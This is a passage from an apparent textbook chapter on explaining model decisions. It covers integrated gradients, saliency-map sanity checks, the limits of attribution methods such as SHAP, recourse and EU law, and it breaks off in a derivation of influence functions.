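A gradient describes how a function behaves only very near the input. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at *x* = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and so is gradient times input. This problem is called *saturation*. The loan decision is an extreme case because it switches from approval to refusal at a score of 55 and is flat everywhere else. At the applicant's score of 60, its gradient is zero for every column. An analyst who uses gradients therefore has to explain the score rather than the decision.

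Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function to motivate *integrated gradients*. Their method follows a straight line from a reference input *x*′ to the input *x* and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

Here *F* is the model's output, and *α* runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the input being explained. For min(*x*, 1), with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

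The formula follows from the chain rule. As *α* increases, each part of the input moves at the constant rate *xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*, so the output changes at the rate

d*F*/d*α* = Σ (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called *completeness*. Completeness holds for functions that are continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere, which covers ordinary ReLU networks but not the loan decision with its sudden jump.

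*L* and *D* both equal *α* along the line from a reference of all zeros to the refused applicant. The gradient for income is 10 + 30*α*, which averages 25, and the gradient for debt is 20 + 30*α*, which averages 35. These averages are also the Shapley values from zero, and they add up to 60.

Software approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points, and we can use completeness to check whether there are enough. With four equally spaced points, the last being the applicant herself, the scores are 28.75 and 38.75, which add up to 67.5. With twenty points, the total is 61.5. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

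| Method | Question it answers | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Which tiny changes would move the score fastest? | One gradient |
| Gradient times input | What would each part add if the model were linear? | One gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Which tiny changes matter on average near this input? | One gradient per noisy copy |
| Guided Backprop | Unclear | One modified backward pass |
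| Grad-CAM | Which regions contain features that raise the class score? | One gradient, back to the last convolutional layer |
| LRP | How does the output divide under the chosen rule? | One backward pass with special rules |
| Integrated gradients | How does the change from the reference input divide? | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |

### The case for integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which method is best, partly because deletion tests rely on unnatural images. They therefore argued from properties that any attribution method should have. One is *implementation invariance*, which requires a method to give the same scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input.

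LRP lacks this property. For non-negative inputs, the functions max(*x*₁ − 1 − *x*₂, 0) and max(max(*x*₁ − 1, 0) − *x*₂, 0) are equal. At *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, both return 1. The basic LRP rule, leaving out the constant, gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for a network built the first way, but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients from zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. This difference is not necessarily a flaw in LRP, because someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its output may want the explanation to reflect the network's internal steps.

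Only methods that integrate the gradient along a path from the reference input to the actual input satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two further properties: any part of the input that the function ignores scores zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of their scores. Among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients, which uses a straight line, always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites further theorems from 2025 that also lead to integrated gradients, but notes that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

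Averaging over several paths allows other methods, such as Shapley values, which change one input at a time, in every possible order. Shapley values agree with integrated gradients on the loan, but not on min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3 with a reference of zero. Integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to *x*₁ because it is the smaller input all along the line. Shapley values give each input one half because the output stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

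In their examples, the scores exposed flaws in two models. A model that classified questions by the type of answer they needed had learned to treat the name "charles" as a signal for a yes/no question. In a chemistry model, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to discover that the network's design did not properly combine information about atoms and pairs of atoms.

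The straight-line path can also distort the scores. The flat stretch of min(*x*, 1) adds nothing, but on flat stretches in a real network the gradient is small and erratic, and the small values accumulate. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that stretches where the output barely changes can substantially alter the final scores. On image classifiers, leaving them out made the scores more faithful and less sensitive to noise.

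### The sanity checks

A saliency map that outlines a bird looks right to most people, whether or not the network used the outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not rely on how a map looks. Both compare a method's maps for the trained network with its maps for a network that cannot have learned the task. If the maps are similar, the method cannot be used to find out what the trained network learned.

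The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers. The *cascading* version starts with the layer nearest the output and works down to the input, computing new maps at each stage. The *independent* version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, in 17 stages, and also on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

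In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until its accuracy on those images exceeded 95%. The network could only memorise the shuffled labels, so its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. A method that gives similar maps for this network and one trained on the true labels is not explaining the relation between images and labels.

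They measured similarity in four ways:

- *Rank correlation with signs* compares the order of the pixels from most negative to most positive.
- *Rank correlation of absolute values* ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the class.
- The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares averages, variances and covariances in small patches.
- The last measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

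All four were close to zero when Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with random noise.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially both as the weights became random and when the labels were shuffled. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backprop map was almost indistinguishable from the one for the same network with completely random weights.

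Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The correlation stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from the reference. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers and found that the products still looked like the images.

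They also ran an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants. A network with a single convolutional layer shows how this can happen. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge. The gradient map therefore traces edges even when the network's weights are random.

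The results do not show that Guided Backprop's maps are completely independent of the model. Adebayo and colleagues write in one passage that the maps did not change however much of the model was random, but elsewhere they call them almost unchanged, and shuffling the labels visibly altered them. Even then, the maps highlighted most of the digit, which a viewer could mistake for a sensible explanation. The paper's code page, *sanity checks saliency*, includes a notebook for examining Guided Backprop under cascading randomisation.

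### Objections to the checks

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) criticised an early workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network does. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same digit automatically agree on most pixels. Two otherwise random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zeros in the same places.

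When Sundararajan and Taly excluded the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Most of the remaining correlation came from multiplying by the input, since random gradients multiplied by the same image gave 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They tested only integrated gradients, on 50 images of digits, and did not claim to show that its maps are trustworthy.

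In their full paper, Adebayo and colleagues report correlations with and without signs. They argue that the numerical difference does little to help someone looking at a picture in which the bird is still visible. Sundararajan and Taly largely agree. They accept that viewers can lose information when software turns the scores into pictures, and they recommend showing positive and negative scores separately.

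Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. In MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A correct map for the trained network should highlight it, but a map for a random network might too, and the resemblance would come from the task rather than a flaw in the method. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. One task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

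Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps, and a method's failure on an ordinary task still counts even if the method passes on a task designed to separate the two networks. But their experiments show that the task, rather than the method, can cause a failure. They also conclude that, on a suitable task, the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test and a removal test rank methods differently. For the removal test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell, using 1,000 photographs and three networks. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, although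 Guided Backprop had done worse than all three on the randomisation test.

Binder and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that noise scores well. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, which makes their SSIM very small, so a method can look sensitive to the model because its maps are erratic. The second is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group of equal number, the group with smaller activations has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output once the weights are random.

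Several of these critics had helped invent LRP, and they acknowledge that blurring patches is also an imperfect test. But their argument about noise does not depend on that experiment. They recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test, never to rank the methods that pass. None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model.

Later work has adjusted the procedure accordingly. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still randomises the network but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) also randomises from the input upwards, which destroys the low-level features that survive the original procedure. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measures the relative increase in the map's complexity when every weight is random, instead of comparing pairs of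 maps. An increase from 4 to 5 would count as 0.25.

### Attention weights

Many language models compute attention weights, which set how strongly the activations for one word feed into those for another. These weights can be read without computing a gradient and can carry information about what influenced an output, but raw weights don't measure that influence. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to using them as attributions because a word can also affect the output by other routes, such as the memory cell of a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the attention weights in text classifiers often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effects of removing words. They could also substitute very different weights with almost no change in the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in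 *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had picked the substitutes separately for each example, without training a model to produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models, the alternative weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler classifier. AT2 uses attention weights, but it first learns from removal experiments how far to rely on each attention head.

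### Transformers, language models and tables

Gradient methods need an extra step for text. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and the method scores each number. The analyst must then combine these scores into one per word, usually by adding them. Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the reference for each word. This list doesn't correspond to any real word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

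The attention layers in transformers, the design behind most current language models, multiply activations together, just as the loan formula multiplies *L* by *D*. Gradient times input counts such a product once for each factor, so its scores may not add up to the output. LRP needs a rule for dividing a product's relevance between its factors.

Deng and colleagues (2025) report that researchers now apply attribution methods to image transformers and large language models, but that no test of faithfulness is generally accepted. They show that nine common methods produce markedly different maps for the same photograph of a bird. In the clearest comparison for language models so far, the removal-based method ContextCite matched or beat gradient scores at predicting the effect of deleting a sentence from the prompt.

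In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained small networks on artificial tables with 20 columns, of which only five or six affected the outcome. On the task with interacting columns, integrated gradients had an average rank correlation of 0.432 with the columns' true importance, compared with 0.431 for gradient times input, 0.466 for SHAP and 0.230 for LIME. Explaining 1,000 test records took about 2 seconds with integrated gradients, 0.01 seconds with gradient times input and 33 seconds with SHAP. Katakam's own method, a filtered version of gradient times input, had the highest correlation on all three tasks.

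This benchmark's ranking may favour methods similar in form to gradient times input, because Katakam calculated the true importance for the two nonlinear tasks by applying gradient times input to the rule that generated the data. The networks had also memorised their training data, including its random errors, so they may have relied on irrelevant columns. Integrated gradients placed 53% of its total score on such columns in the interaction task, which could reflect a fault in the method, the network's actual use of those columns, or both.

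### Checks before relying on a map

An analyst can test how much integrated gradients depend on the reference input by changing it. For the applicant, replacing the zero reference with her debt-free neighbour changes the scores from 25 and 35 to 0 and 50, just as it changed the Shapley values. For an image, the analyst can try black, white, blurred and noisy references. A black reference hides any reliance on black pixels, so a dark lesion on a scan may score zero even if the network relies on it heavily. If the highlighted region moves when the reference changes, the report should name the reference and the comparison it stands for. For each reference, the scores should also add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference. The integrated gradients formula for a linear model in the paper by Adebayo and colleagues fails this check because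 it gives scores half the correct size.

The analyst can test a map by randomising the network's weights and computing the map again, once with only the output layer random and once with every layer random. When comparing the maps, the analyst should keep the signs of the scores and leave out pixels that score zero by construction. If the map barely changes, it should not be used to explain the decision, unless the network's output barely changed either, which can happen when connections bypass the randomised layer. A map that changes completely has passed only a minimum test, because pure noise would pass too.

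To test the scores by direct removal, the analyst replaces the highest-scoring parts of the input, runs the model and checks whether the output falls further than when the same number of random parts are replaced. The analyst should also test low-scoring parts, because saturation can give an important input a low score. In the example of min(*x*, 1) at *x* = 2, the gradient is zero, but replacing the input with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The test is worth repeating with a second kind of replacement, such as a blur instead of a grey patch.

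## What an input attribution can and cannot tell its reader

A correctly calculated attribution can still mislead, because readers often draw conclusions that its definition does not support. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) describe researchers who wanted to know which eligibility criteria a cancer trial could drop without changing its measured effect on survival. The researchers took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect, which the definition of a Shapley value does not guarantee.

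### "Raising this input would raise the output"

A reader can't tell from a SHAP or integrated gradients score alone whether raising an input will raise or lower the model's output. Consider two models with a single input, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*². Both output 0 at a reference input of 0, and both output 1 at an input of 1. SHAP and integrated gradients produce scores that add up to the change in output, so both methods must give the only input a score of 1 in each model. But at *x* = 1 the slope of *f* is 1 and the slope of *g* is −1. Raising the input to 1.1 raises *f* to 1.1 and lowers *g* to 0.88.

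Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by treating the reader as someone who runs a statistical test. The reader uses only the scores to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. *Specificity* is the probability of choosing the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of choosing the second when it is true. Each is calculated for the worst case among all models that fit the true hypothesis. Guessing without the scores always gives a total of 1; a coin flip, for example, gives 0.5 for each. They prove that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a total above 1.

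It holds under four conditions:

- The method is *complete*, so its scores add up to the change in output.
- The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The reference includes values outside the range that the reader is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave as the hypotheses describe within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units satisfy this unless they are very small.

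The proof works because the score depends on the model's behaviour at the reference, which may be far from the input. Suppose we keep *f*(*x*) = *x* near 1 but change the model elsewhere, so that its output at 0 is 5. The score drops from 1 to −4, although the model is unchanged near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such changes can produce any score, whatever the model does near the input. So for any score, there is a model that rises near the input and another that falls there.

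The plain gradient does distinguish *f* from *g*, since it is 1 for one and −1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. It can fail for larger changes, as it does for the loan decision, where every gradient is zero.

The theorem applies to readers who know only the scores. If they also know that the model is linear, they can recover the direction from the score and the distance to the reference. The theorem does not cover inputs that take only two values, as the loan columns do. It is also a worst-case result, so typical models might behave better. To examine this, Bilodeau and colleagues considered the very simple models *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of references, the score and the slope differed in sign at least a quarter of the time.

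They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and examined 20 test examples. They moved one input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then checked whether the scores predicted if raising the input gave a higher output than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

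SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. No method did much better than guessing on the images, but those results are harder to interpret because each input was a single pixel, and people usually want to know about regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. They give a formula for testing whether an output depends on an input. Let *ε* be the smallest change in output that matters, *δ* the width of the range to search, and *L* the fastest rate at which the output can change. With *n* queries at random points,

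sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

and the test never reports a dependence that does not exist. For *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries find it with a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply when several inputs can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the same standard takes about 20,000 queries. An analyst also needs to know *L*, or at least an upper limit for it, which is difficult for a large network.

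### What an explanation rules out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a reader learns about the model as a whole from an explanation. Before seeing the explanation, the reader knows the model's output for one input and perhaps what kind of model it is. Many functions fit that knowledge. The explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation.

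Günther and colleagues count an explanation as *informative* only if the functions it leaves possible are less complex as a group than those that were possible before. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a group can fit random labels. Knowing that a smooth function has a slope of 1 at one point excludes every function with a different slope there. But the remaining functions can still do almost anything a short distance away, so the group is as flexible as before.

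By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals, which show an altered input with a different outcome, are also uninformative about differentiable functions, and anchors, which are rules meant to hold near the input, are uninformative about decision trees.

These explanations become informative when the reader also knows that the model is simple. For gradients, this means knowing that the function has small slopes and little curvature; for SHAP scores and anchors, that the trees are shallow; and for counterfactuals, that there is a limit on how fast the output can change. An explanation also becomes informative if the developer can state that it holds throughout a region around the input. For the model *g*, a developer could not truthfully say that the slope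 is −1 everywhere between 0 and 1, because it is 3 at 0.

The two sets of results on gradients are compatible. Bilodeau and colleagues find gradients reliable for tiny changes, but a gradient can be correct at one point and still reveal almost nothing about the rest of the function. Günther and colleagues go further and call current explanations of single decisions meaningless unless the developer vouches for simplicity or stability. Their claim is too strong for a reader who only wants to know about a tiny change to one input, but it is a fair warning to a regulator who hopes to learn from one applicant's scores how the model treats other people.

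### "A high score means the input is informative about the task"

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. They concluded that the classifier had learned the watermark as a shortcut and that LRP had exposed it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a highlight depends on what the model has learned.

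Clark and colleagues collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the *confounded* version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the *balanced* version, half of each class had it, so the watermark did not help to predict the label. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks to classify the photographs in each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points.

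The classifiers trained on confounded images did learn the shortcut. Clark and colleagues scored each classifier by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that the classifier rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. Classifiers trained on confounded images scored 0.92 on new confounded images but only 0.79 on balanced ones, while those trained on balanced images scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

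If attributions revealed shortcuts, the watermark should have scored much higher for classifiers trained on confounded images than for those trained on balanced ones. Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. They did this for integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), two versions of LRP and a method called Deconvolution. The ratio was typically about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever images the classifier had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the type of training images explained at most 3%.

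An edge detector that uses no model produced a similar pattern. To separate edges from brightness, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that larger numbers meant darker pixels. The pictures looked the same and the classifiers performed about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave watermarked areas lower scores instead of higher ones. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three groups of classifiers. These scores depended heavily on how the software stored brightness. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark.

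A second study changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel a higher score in brighter images, whether or not lightness had predicted the class during training.

The watermark received the highest scores for the classifiers trained without watermarks, which may not be an error. Their performance fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones, so the unfamiliar watermark probably affected their outputs. The comparison between confounded and balanced training is stronger evidence against the methods, because the watermark received very similar scores for two groups of classifiers that responded to it very differently. However, the experiment used only one network design and default settings, and ignoring the signs of the scores may have hidden a difference, as it did in the randomisation tests of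 integrated gradients.

An input can also matter to a model without being informative on its own. Suppose a thermometer's reading is the patient's fever plus an error caused by the room, and a second sensor measures only that error. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to the fever, but the model needs it to correct the first, and the output's gradient with respect to it is −1. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*. A high attribution score correctly reflects the model's use of it, but a doctor who took it for a symptom of fever would be wrong. Removing it as a suspected shortcut would make the model worse.

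These results do not show whether the horse classifier relied on its watermark. An analyst can test this by removing the watermark from a horse photograph, adding it to a picture of a car, and checking whether the outputs change. The analyst can also compute the same attribution for a model trained on data where the watermark is balanced across classes. If that map looks the same, the highlight is not evidence of a shortcut.

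### "A zero score means the input is irrelevant"

A model's output might fall from 1 at *x* = 0 to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5, then rise back to 1 at *x* = 1. An input of 1, compared with a reference of 0, has an attribution score of zero because the score is the net change in output, and the fall and rise cancel. Yet lowering the input to 0.5 would halve the output.

Cancellation can also occur between inputs, as in the two-input model for which SHAP scored the decisive input zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a small decision tree with three inputs. The tree returns 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it returns 0, 4 or 7, depending on the other two. For the case (1, 1, 2), the output can change only if the first input does. But with all combinations equally likely, SHAP gives the first input 0,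 the second 0.083 and the third −0.5. Fixing the first input raises the average output if the third is already fixed and lowers it otherwise, so the changes again cancel.

Létoffé and colleagues also construct a model with two numerical inputs and a continuous output in which the decisive input scores zero, so the problem is not limited to models whose output jumps between categories. They argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many studies that rely on SHAP.

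One answer, as before, is that the score describes only a departure from an average. Another is to choose a more relevant comparison. Suppose the reference for the decision tree is the single case (0, 0, 2), where the output is 0. Restoring the first input then raises the output to 1, and restoring the second does nothing, so the Shapley values are 1, 0 and 0, as a reader would expect. But using a single reference does not always solve the problem. The falling and rising model above uses one, and still produces a misleading zero.

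Létoffé and colleagues describe a third answer, that SHAP has proved useful in practice and that experts can check its results. They reply that popularity does not make a method rigorous and that expert checking is unreliable for complex models. Their tool, nuSHAP, uses a sample of cases to estimate their alternative scores, which are based on whether fixing some inputs guarantees the decision. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tables and a set of handwritten digits, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few inputs. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small table of flowers, 0.37 on census data and 0.0 on the digits.

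They summarise this as essentially no correlation, which fits the results for the digits but not for the smallest tables. The comparison shows that SHAP's ranking may not identify the inputs that could change a decision. It cannot show which tool is right, because the two measure different things. When a zero score matters, such as one for a protected characteristic, the analyst should rerun the model after varying that input, both alone and together with other inputs.

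### "There is one right ranking"

Attribution methods can rank the same inputs differently for the same model and decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues found substantial disagreement between LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods, and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve it.

Han and colleagues, whose work Günther and colleagues cite, explain part of this by treating many methods as ways to approximate the model with a simpler function. The approximations differ in how far from the input they extend. For example, the model *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² has a slope of −1 at *x* = 1, but a straight line through its outputs at 0.5 and 1 has a slope of 0, and one through its outputs at 0 and 1 has a slope of 1. Each line is accurate for its own comparison. Han and colleagues also show, as Bilodeau and colleagues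 report, that for any of the perturbation-based methods there is some region in which the attribution does not match the model. No method can therefore be best for every question, so an analyst should choose the size of the input change before choosing a method.

Rankings also differ between models that make the same decisions. On 24 datasets, Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The study computed SHAP scores only for cases on which all five models agreed, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.415 for a tree-based model paired with a logistic regression.

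In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models had different sets of top three inputs, which are the ones a reader would notice first. On census data, one tree-based model's scores emphasised marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's emphasised education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination could raise a concern about one model and not the other, even though both made the same prediction.

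Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, because trees can represent combinations of inputs that a weighted sum cannot. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the software. The gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 with LIME. In what the paper calls its central result, pairs of XGBoost models (a common kind of tree-based model) trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly. But XGBoost does no random sampling by default, so a new seed normally produces the same model.

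If one lender's model uses income and another's uses postal area, correct explanations of their refusals should differ. If the first lender refuses an applicant, an explanation of its deployed model shows her why, but it does not show that every accurate model would have refused her because of her income.

Correlated inputs make such disagreement likely even when the type of model stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties of a ranking of inputs. A ranking is *faithful* if it follows the model's scores, *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of inputs. This sense of *complete* is unrelated to scores adding up to a total.

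Suppose that retraining sometimes produces a model that gives income a higher score than postal area, and sometimes one that does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first every time, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to every model that has the opposite order. Caraker and colleagues prove this for importance over a whole dataset, but the argument also applies to one applicant whenever two models rank her inputs in opposite orders.

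The proposed method, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains many models with different random seeds, averages their SHAP scores and reports a tie when two inputs are interchangeable. Suppose half the retrained loan models use income and the other half use postal area in its place. With the whole population as the baseline, interventional SHAP gives 16.25 points to whichever column a model uses and none to the other. Averaged across the models, income and postal area get 8.125 points each, while debt keeps its 21.25.

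The tie is useful because it shows that the data cannot separate income from postal area. But those 8.125 points for her address would mislead an applicant refused by the original formula, because that formula never uses her address. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their average explains what a type of model tends to learn, not what one model did. A lender can report the deployed model's own scores and state separately how much they vary across retrained models.

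Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and estimate that averaging at least 25 models reduces reversals to below 1%. Their predictions about the size of the problem are less reliable than the proof. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.95, their basic formula predicts that a boosted tree model will favour one over the other by a factor of 10.26. In their tests, the factor was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth.

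### "This tells the applicant what to change"

Advice on how to get a different decision is called *recourse*. An attribution may fail to provide it because, as with *f* and *g*, the score does not determine which way to change the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose scores change smoothly with the input can fail at points where the best direction of change reverses.

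A lender might approve loans below €5,000 under one scheme and above €15,000 under another, but refuse everything in between. An applicant who asks for €9,900 is closer to the lower limit and should ask for less, while one who asks for €10,100 should ask for more. If a positive score means "ask for more" and a negative score means "ask for less", the score must jump between these two nearly identical applicants. A score that changes smoothly must instead pass through zero, which leaves a refused applicant at that point without advice. Stability is usually a virtue in an explanation, but here it conflicts with useful advice. The lender can avoid the conflict by listing both options.

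Even a correct direction describes only how the model's prediction changes. Changing a suppressor, such as the room's error in the thermometer example, would alter the prediction without making the patient healthier. An applicant cannot change some inputs, such as age, and changing one input in real life may change others. Someone who takes a second job to raise her income may have to move, which would change her postal area.

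In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

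The judgment does not prescribe or rule out any attribution method. But for the reasons that Bilodeau and colleagues give, the person could not learn from a list of SHAP scores alone how different data would have changed the result. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also creates a right to an explanation, and Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations of single decisions could satisfy it without further information about the model. They also note that a model's owner can make attributions look innocent.

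In the loan example, the lender can answer the Court's question by rerunning the formula with a higher income or with lower debt. Either change would have led to approval.

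## Tracing a decision to training examples with influence functions

Input attributions explain a loan refusal in terms of the applicant's own data. But the model was trained on past borrowers' records, so an applicant or an auditor may also want to know which of those records influenced the applicant's score. The most direct way to find out is *leave-one-out retraining*, which retrains the model without one example and measures the change in the output. A lender with 100,000 records would need 100,000 more training runs to rank them all, so most methods try to estimate the change without retraining.

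### Deriving the estimate

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The method gives a training example slightly more weight, instead of deleting it, and calculates how fast the model's parameters change in response.

Let *R*(*θ*) be the average loss over *n* training examples, and let *θ̂* be the trained parameters, which minimise it. If example *z* gets an extra weight of *ε*, training minimises *R*(*θ*) + *εL*(*z*, *θ*) instead, where *L* is the loss on a single example. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

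∇*R*(*θ*) + *ε*∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0

For a tiny *ε*, the parameters move only a small distance Δ from *θ̂*. Over that distance, the gradient of *R* changes from zero to about *H*Δ. Here *H* is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. Substituting and solving gives Δ ≈ −*εH*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*). Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so deleting one corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*. Multiplying by the gradient of the output *f* converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output:

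change in *f* from removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f*(*θ̂*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*)

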